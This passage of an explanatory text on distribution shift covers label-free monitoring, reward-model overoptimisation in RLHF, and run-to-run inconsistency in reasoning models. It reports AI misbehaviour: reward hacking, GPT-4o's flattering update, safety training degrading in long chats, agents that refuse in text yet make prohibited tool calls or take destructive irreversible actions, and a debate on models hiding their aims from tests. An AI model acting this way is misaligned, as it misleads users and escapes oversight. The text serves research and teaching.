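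Disagreement between separately trained networks has a related weakness, because it measures variance and not bias. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on corrupted images, most of the added error was bias, but disagreement also rose, so it would have given some warning. In the example of hospitals A and B, however, every well-trained network learns the scanner marks, so at a third hospital they would all make much the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

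### Unfamiliar inputs and misplaced confidence

Two-sample tests and D3M check a batch of inputs, whereas an out-of-distribution detector checks one input at a time and can therefore hold back a single doubtful case. The relative Mahalanobis distance in the table, which comes from such a detector, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for how much each feature usually varies. Google's quality check did a similar job in the Thai clinics, where its false alarms caused problems.

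Hodge and colleagues use road signs to distinguish several kinds of unfamiliar input. A car built for Europe might encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions its makers planned for. It might also encounter a European sign that appears in only a few training images, or one that its network failed to learn because of how the developers set up the training. A detector for unusual images has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign, but it could easily miss a sign that the network never learned even though it was in the training data.

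If a network is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so an operator could also estimate accuracy without labels by averaging the network's confidence scores. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested calibration under shift in a large comparison of methods on images, text and advertising data. Good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration under shift, and calibration generally got worse as the shift grew.

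One method they tested was temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. It worked well on similar data but much less well on heavily shifted data, because the constant corrects only the overconfidence present in the held-out examples. Averaging several separately trained networks gave the best results overall. The networks tested are now old, but D'Amour and colleagues' retinal networks showed the same problem with a new type of camera.

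### Why no monitor can do without an assumption

Suppose a network labels 1,000 new pictures as "cat" or "not cat". Its answers could all be right, or half of them could be wrong. The pictures and answers are the same in both cases, so any estimate of accuracy calculated from them alone must also be the same. To rule out either case, the operator has to assume something about how the correct labels relate to the pictures.

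Different assumptions can lead to very different estimates. The inspection system described earlier flagged 90% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones. Half of the parts in its training data were faulty, so it flagged half of them overall. Suppose that it now flags only 14%. Under label shift, only the share of faulty parts, q, has changed, so

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14.

This gives q = 5%, and the system's accuracy is still 90%. But half of the parts may still be faulty, with a dirty lens now hiding most of the faults. If the system flags 18% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones, it again flags 14% overall, but its accuracy is only 54%.

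Inspecting 185 randomly chosen parts by hand would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for a held-out test. This works for any kind of shift, provided the sample comes from current production. For many operators, this would be a better use of effort than building a more elaborate monitor.

Labels that arrive late can still guide repairs. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied a model of credit risk on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. Their rule compares inputs from year to year and waits for the loans' outcomes. After a moderate shift, it corrects the model's probabilities if they have become inaccurate, and after a severe one it retrains the model. This cut the cost of retraining by about 73% compared with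 retraining every year, with a modest loss in AUC. The saving depends on their estimate that retraining costs five times as much as correcting the probabilities.

### Population changes and pipeline faults

A dirty lens changes how a system records the world, not the world itself. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating these two kinds of change separately. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, or because a software fault replaces some of their records with zeros.

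Suppose that 10% of subscribers are inactive, and that 60% of inactive subscribers and 10% of active ones leave, so 15% leave overall. If a fault erases the activity of half the subscribers at random, 55% now appear inactive. Importance weighting would treat them all as inactive and predict that 37.5% will leave, although the true figure is still 15%. The fault has changed what a recorded zero means, and therefore the relation between the recorded input and the outcome. The same is true when software reads Fahrenheit as Celsius, which Hodge and colleagues class as covariate shift.

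Leest and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a model's performance without labels. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport matches each new record with a labelled old one, and assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines a model's sensitivity with the share of its alarms that are correct.

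| What changed | Old score reused | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but less accurate than reusing the old score when it did not. Neither method helped when both changes occurred together.

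Their own method starts from old records with known outcomes. If a fault has left 60% of ages missing, for example, they delete 60% of the ages from the old records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then weight the old records to match the current population, using only the variables that the fault did not affect. They run the model on these altered records to estimate its current performance, and run it again with the fault removed to show how much a repair would gain.

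On 12 public datasets with missing values, the average error in the F1 score was 0.026 with this method, 0.040 with importance weighting and 0.048 with the old score reused. This method was usually the best elsewhere too, but reusing the old score gave a slightly smaller error in F1 for a model of loan defaults with missing values.

They also followed the music model over 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, a fault affected a large share of the subscriber profiles, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, the method correctly identified a change in monetary units as the fault most worth repairing. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left almost doubled. The simulated faults do not explain that fall, and weighting the old records could not reproduce it.

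All the faults in these experiments were artificial, and for the main results Leest and colleagues assumed that engineers had already identified them. When the researchers hid some of the faults from the method, its errors grew. The method could therefore help a company whose systems log failed data transfers and software updates, but it would help less with faults that nobody has noticed, such as the reversed X-rays at Mount Sinai.

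### What regulators ask after launch

According to the MIT Technology Review article, approval rules for medical AI in the United States and Europe in 2020 focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require a tool to improve patients' outcomes. Regulators have since paid more attention to performance after launch. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", which let a developer get advance approval for specified updates, such as retraining, if the plan describes how the developer will test them.

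In January 2025, draft FDA guidance advised developers of AI-based devices to consider monitoring them after launch and to describe their plans in their applications. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the devices' performance in practice and detect changes in it, but this request imposed no new duties.

European law goes further and makes monitoring a general obligation. The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to plan how they will track a device's performance throughout its life and to actively collect data from its use. The EU's AI Act provides for similar monitoring of high-risk AI systems. In June 2025, Britain tightened its rules on monitoring devices after launch, including those on reporting serious incidents.

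A count of serious incidents would have missed much of what went wrong in these two cases. An unnecessary trip for a patient is not a serious incident, and a missed alert leaves little trace when doctors diagnose the sepsis themselves. Because input monitoring has the limits already described, a manufacturer that must show how well its device performs needs some labels from the clinics that use it. Device rules apply only to software that regulators treat as a device, and hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA clearance.

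## Chatbots tuned against a learned reward

Chatbot developers cause a distribution shift themselves during training, whereas the shifts affecting the hospital networks and weather models came from outside changes. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

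### A shift that training creates

A reward model gives each answer a numerical score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), so a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Fitting the scores to people's choices is ordinary supervised learning, and held-out comparisons give a fair test of the result.

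In the next stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. The chatbot's answers soon differ from the ones people compared. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore lists distribution shift among the central concerns of RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, traces the difficulty to optimising an objective that developers have estimated from data.

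This shift is more dangerous than a random one. In the earlier example of nuisance features, a shift in random directions did little harm, but one aligned against the classifier's weights ruined the classifier. Optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates, so it tends to shift the answers in a harmful direction.

Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the chatbot's average reward is at most C × e. Here e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, and C² is the average squared importance weight, the same quantity that reduced 10,000 storms to the equivalent of 880.

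Suppose a reward model overrates flattering answers by 0.5 and scores all others correctly. If 1% of the answers in its training distribution are flattering, e is 0.05 and the average score is only 0.005 too high. If tuning raises the share of flattering answers to 50%, the average score becomes 0.25 too high. C is about 5.02, so the bound gives 0.251, which is very close to the true error. The bound is rarely this tight, but the example shows how a reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still overrate the answers that tuning produces.

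### An experiment with a stand-in for people

To measure this effect, researchers need the true reward at every stage of training, which would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

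They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model. They measured distance from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

In both cases the gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

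- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling;
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the first one, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2b·d, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its height is a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 and has a height of 1. The KL divergence there is d² = 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers.

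| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten answers are enough to get most of the possible gain in this example, and increasing the number from 147 to 60,000 loses a third of that possible gain. For reinforcement learning, the same derivation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the reward is b·d. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

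### Why the reward falls

Random errors in the scores explain part of the loss. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above average are then only 2 points better than average in expectation. Picking the highest scores therefore partly selects for luck, as it did when the best of 1,000 coin-tossing rules looked perfect. But in this example higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall.

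Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the compared pairs, the reward model may score length itself, and the chatbot then learns to write answers far longer than anyone wants. If this explanation is right, the falling part of the curve is a shift gap. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

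Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the gold reward fell less. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement over one, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped. In language-model training, by contrast, a second pass through the text helped nearly as much as fresh text.

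The larger of the two language models tested did not exploit the proxy more. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

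Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

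### A penalty for moving away

The standard precaution is a KL penalty. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model.

The penalty is a regulariser, like weight decay, but it pulls the chatbot's answers towards those of the original model. The exact solution to the penalised problem multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one answer's reward is two points higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7 when β = 1 and by about 55 when β = 0.5.

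When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so it acted much like early stopping. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

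If the result holds generally, the penalty limits the damage without improving the trade-off, and developers still have to decide how far to optimise the learned reward. Other regularisers may do better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. The gradient penalty gave better results in most tests, especially with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, it did slightly worse than a KL penalty with the reference model periodically reset to the current model.

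### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the reward has a heavy tail, so that the original model produces an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new model raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before, which adds at least 10 to the average reward. For t = 1,000, it gives such answers 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is only 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is about 0.0003, so the model gets the higher average reward with almost no penalty. If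 these high rewards are errors, the chatbot's answers are no better than before, because nearly all of them are unchanged.

With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same change has a KL divergence of about 10 for both values of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors and true quality are independent of each other, both are light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit.

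The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out rare extreme scores. Developers can avoid the problem by capping the reward, but a cap distorts the objective in tasks such as stock trading, where very large gains and losses matter.

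These findings are puzzling because the theorem for light tails predicts no decline, yet Gao and colleagues observed one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real reward models violate the theorem's other condition because their errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary answers, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

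### The value of more comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons, M. In their model the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. Leaving out a constant for how widely the comparisons apply, the gain in true reward from a KL divergence of at most K is limited to roughly

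s·√(2 × the smaller of K and log M).

M comparisons limit the possible gain because they involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best of 2M normally distributed values lies about s·√(2 log 2M) above the average, so no method can gain more than that. A developer should therefore let K grow with log M. Doubling the limit requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

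Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew about as slowly as predicted, but for their smallest reward model they could not tell from the data whether it grew as the square root of log M or as log M. They reweighted or selected sampled answers instead of training a chatbot, and they have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

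Fresh comparisons help more if they come from the chatbot's current answers. Suppose developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model at each one. Adding up k stages of the reinforcement-learning curve, each of length d/k, gives

d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The new term, b·d·log k, is the gain from repeating the labelling. Gao and colleagues derived it by assuming that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. They expect it to fail when the stages are very short. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited labelling budget, and reports earlier work that found the harm among high-scoring answers. The original model rarely produces such answers, so a random sample of its output would contain few of them.

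### The flattering update of April 2025

The gold-model experiments leave out errors in the gold standard itself. People may prefer an answer that is bad for them, and a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly would still reward that answer. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

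The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined badly. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025) on his technology blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

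Several tests missed the fault:

- Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured flattery.
- Safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users.

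The trial with real users is the most instructive of these because its prompts came from actual use, so a shift in the inputs cannot explain why it missed the fault. The trial judged the model by users' ratings, preferences and habits, and the new reward signal also used ratings. A test that shares an error with the reward cannot reveal that error, however many users take part. Dividing deployment error into three terms does not help either, because that method takes the loss as given, and here the loss was wrong.

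The flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the explanation of its cause comes from the company itself, which called it an "early assessment". OpenAI published no rates of flattery before and after the update, and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. Fortune (2025) reported evidence for another possible cause from a hacker, who claimed to have extracted the model's standing instructions before and after the withdrawal and found relevant differences. That comparison can't settle the cause, because OpenAI had changed the instructions to reduce the flattery.

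OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reported that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew longer. For example, the model might at first direct a suicidal user to a crisis line, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented.

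This would be a covariate shift if safety training used mainly short conversations, because the right response to a suicidal user does not depend on how many messages came before. OpenAI observed the weakness itself but gave neither the lengths of its training conversations nor any failure rates by length, so the shift is only a likely explanation.

At that time, ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI later reported that it also sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. In another post, it said that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The method gave the model summaries of earlier safety-relevant context. Without the starting rates, these percentages do not show how often the model still fails.

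### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Another shift is from chat to tool use, as language models increasingly act as agents that can use software to send money or change records. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses to carry it out with tools.

The study used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and chat with tools plus pressure to comply. Fixed rules were used to check every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or bypassing an approval. The table covers 384 harmful requests per model, and its last two columns include only requests that the model had refused in plain chat. All figures are percentages.

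| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to how safely it used tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often. Command R had the lowest rate of unsafe calls because it seldom used tools. Under normal prompting, it called a tool for 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

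The rules also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, too few to explain most of these figures. The prompts for the versions with tools named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Gupta and colleagues suggest that refusal fails to carry over because developers train it mostly on text. However, the researchers tested finished models and did not vary the training, so their experiment measures the failure but does not establish its cause.

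Two other studies found the same kind of failure, but the increases they measured differed greatly. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded no violations in plain chat and violation rates of up to 85% with tools. In some cases, the model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited call anyway. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. The rate at which they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points with tools. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate without tools, and its rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. The studies used different tasks and counted failures differently, so no single figure describes the size of the shift.

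Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in their five models. In four, it was weaker with tools than in plain chat. In all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.86, so it could serve as a warning signal. Restoring the activity to its plain-chat level prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

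Adding safety reminders to the standing instructions was a simpler remedy. Compared with neutral instructions, the reminders reduced how often models made unsafe calls after refusing in chat, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

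## Reasoning models that fail differently on each run

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so they make more random choices that can change the result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of these models' error varies from run to run. They compare errors that vary to industrial accidents, and errors that stay the same to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

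### Repeated runs of one model

In the experiments on image networks, variance measured how much predictions changed when researchers retrained a network. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each trained model fixed and gave it the same task at least 30 times. Variance here is the spread of the results over these runs, and bias is the error of the average result. A fault caused by one unlucky training run would count as variance in the earlier experiments but as bias here, because it affects every answer.

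Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 24 of 30 runs, with right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored 0. The average score is 0.8, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total error is their sum, 0.20, so the incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. A model that gave the same wrong answer in all 30 runs would have an incoherence of 0. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

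They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, which has models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from four sources:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with multiple-choice answers;
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, from which they took 500 tasks that ask an agent to fix faults in real software, with unit tests to check each repair;
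- questions about safety, for example whether the model would accept being disconnected.

For GPQA and MMLU, the solved examples that came before the question also varied, with ten sets of examples and three runs per set. Some of the variance on these two tests therefore comes from the prompt. The main multiple-choice results use a version of the decomposition for logarithmic loss, and squared error gave similar patterns.

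### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Errors were more incoherent on questions with longer reasoning, for every model and kind of task. In the coding tasks, where they counted actions instead of tokens, o4-mini had the highest incoherence at the start and o3-mini had the steepest rise. Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

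Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs had much higher incoherence, while average accuracy was similar. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model that has become confused may both write more and give an unpredictable answer.

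Another of their results points towards that explanation. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives models more opportunity to notice and correct mistakes. If length alone caused incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found a related but weak pattern in long conversations. Among failed agents, 0.43% of those with the least reasoning in their text gave self-contradictory explanations, compared with 1.89% of those with the most. The correlation was only 0.04, and the contradictions were within one agent's explanation, not between runs.

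### The mixed effect of size

On easy MMLU questions, errors became less incoherent as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3, another open model family, but not in Llama 3.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer effect in small transformers trained to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser takes short steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict each step from the current position. They then took 2,048 steps on their own, from 4,096 starting points. Larger transformers ended nearer the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as the transformers grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned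 the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

In this experiment, unlike the others, the variance must come from the different starting points, because the transformers always chose the most probable next digit and so always followed the same path from a given start. In a LessWrong critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) adds that the small transformers missed the target because they lacked ability. Their bias is therefore weak evidence about whether a capable model would pursue a goal of its own.

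In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data and found that the ratio can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. The example with 24 right answers shows why. If a model is right with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, equals its accuracy, p.

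This tendency is even stronger in the logarithmic version, which averages the answers in a way that gives nearly all the weight to the most common one. If that answer is right, the bias almost disappears and the remaining error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues calculated that a model that is right in eight of nine runs has an incoherence of 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once has an incoherence of 0.125.

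An example with two models and 100 questions shows how this affects comparisons. The weaker model always gives the same wrong answer to 50 questions and answers the other 50 correctly in 80% of runs. Its total error is 50 + 10 = 60, of which 10 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.17. The stronger model always gives the same wrong answer to only 10 questions and answers the other 90 correctly in 90% of runs. Its total error is 10 + 9 = 19, of which 9 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.47. The stronger model's incoherence is almost three times as high, even though it departs from its usual answer slightly less often.

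Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. This is compatible with the original result, which concerns the make-up of the errors and not their number. Larger models are more consistent overall, but they make so many fewer consistent errors that inconsistent ones can form a larger share of the errors that remain.

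The finding about reasoning length is harder to explain in this way. Accuracy was lower on questions with long reasoning, which would tend to lower the ratio, but the measured ratio rose. Errors in the answer key could still contribute, because Hägele and colleagues assume that the key is always right. If the key is wrong on an easy question, a model that always answers correctly is scored as consistently wrong, which makes its errors on easy questions look less incoherent than they are.

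### Averaging and voting

Averaging several runs reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged, as it does for ensembles of separately trained models. In the example, averaging four independent runs divides the variance by four, from 0.16 to 0.04, while the squared bias stays at 0.04. The error falls from 0.20 to 0.08 and the incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. More runs would reduce the error further, but not below the squared bias of 0.04.

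Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA. They had the model answer each question 320 times, giving a probability for every option each time, and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance was inversely proportional to group size.

If a question has a fixed list of answers, a vote can do better than an average. A model that is right in 80% of independent runs wins a vote of five about 94% of the time, and a larger vote is almost always right. But voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express this condition as

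p − κ(1 − p) > 0,

where p is the probability of the right answer and κ is the share of wrong answers that agree on the most popular wrong one. Suppose p is 0.4. If half of the wrong answers agree, the left-hand side is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and a large enough vote finds the right answer. If 90% of them agree, it is 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, and more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win.

Shen and Yao found that when a vote of 20 runs failed, the wrong answers clustered on one option more than chance would produce, and did so more strongly in larger models and in models built for reasoning. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models can be more incoherent on hard questions. However, Shen and Yao looked only at questions on which the vote failed, while the incoherence ratio also includes questions that a model usually gets right, where nearly all the error counts as variance.

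Reasoning for longer did not always correct a bias either. Shen and Yao first asked Qwen3-8B to answer without reasoning, and it got 42% of one set of narrative puzzles wrong. After full reasoning, it gave the same wrong answer to 62% of the puzzles it had missed.

Asking different models gave better results. When a model's answer changed partway through its reasoning, three other models solved the problem without seeing either answer, and their answers determined the final one. For Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy over seven tests by about 3 percentage points. The three other models included much larger ones, so part of the gain may come from their greater ability.

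### Irreversible actions

Averaging is much harder for agents because they act on the world. An operator can have four copies of a model answer an exam question separately and then combine the answers, but if four copies of an agent each send a payment, all four payments go through. Hägele and colleagues point out that errors also build up over a sequence of actions unless corrected, and that an agent can seldom undo its actions and try again.

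If an agent takes 100 steps and has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If five copies voted before each step and made their mistakes independently, the chance of a wrong majority at any step would be about 1 in 100,000, and the chance over the whole task would be about 0.1%. Voting requires five times the computation and a set of actions that the copies can compare, and it fails if the copies share a bias.

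Some plans cannot be combined, even before anyone acts on them. If one copy's plan is to steer left around an obstacle and another's is to steer right, the average of the two leads straight into it, so the operator has to choose one plan and keep to it.

Software is an easier case, because several agents can work on separate copies of a program and the operator can keep the version that passes the most tests. Even then, the final result may not show harm done along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined agents on tasks of 20 to 200 steps and found that some runs scored as successes included irreversible, destructive actions.

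### Critics and replies

RobertM's main objection is that a ratio does not show how large the bias is. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its errors are almost entirely incoherent, but he thinks this does not rule out that it would coherently pursue goals against people's interests. One of the paper's co-authors replied that such a model would be much better than one dominated by bias, because any unintended goal would differ between copies and over time. The co-author added that developers try to reduce total error without specifically targeting how it divides between bias and variance, so the division is worth studying.

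The objection holds for comparisons between models. A model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01 has a quarter of the squared bias and a tenth of the error of the model in the earlier example. But its incoherence is 0.5 rather than 0.8, which makes it look worse if bias is the main worry. The bias itself is therefore a more useful measure for anyone worried about consistent misbehaviour.

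RobertM also argues that the paper assumes models do not hide their aims. A model that does could behave well in every test, and its few errors could look random. The co-author replied that a deceptive model fits the framework because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want, which is bias. That is correct for the model's behaviour after deployment, but the experiments measured bias on test questions. If the model behaves differently then, the difference is a shift gap, which repeating the tests cannot reveal.

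Another objection is that incoherence combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, never check a fact it could easily have looked up, or weigh two conflicting rules wrongly. Researchers could tell these apart by repeating the instruction just before the agent decides, or prompting it to gather more information, and seeing which failures disappear.

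Variation between runs is not always a failure. Graham and colleagues note that a perfectly coherent model may answer differently because a question has several readings, or because the model has no preference between the options. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random.

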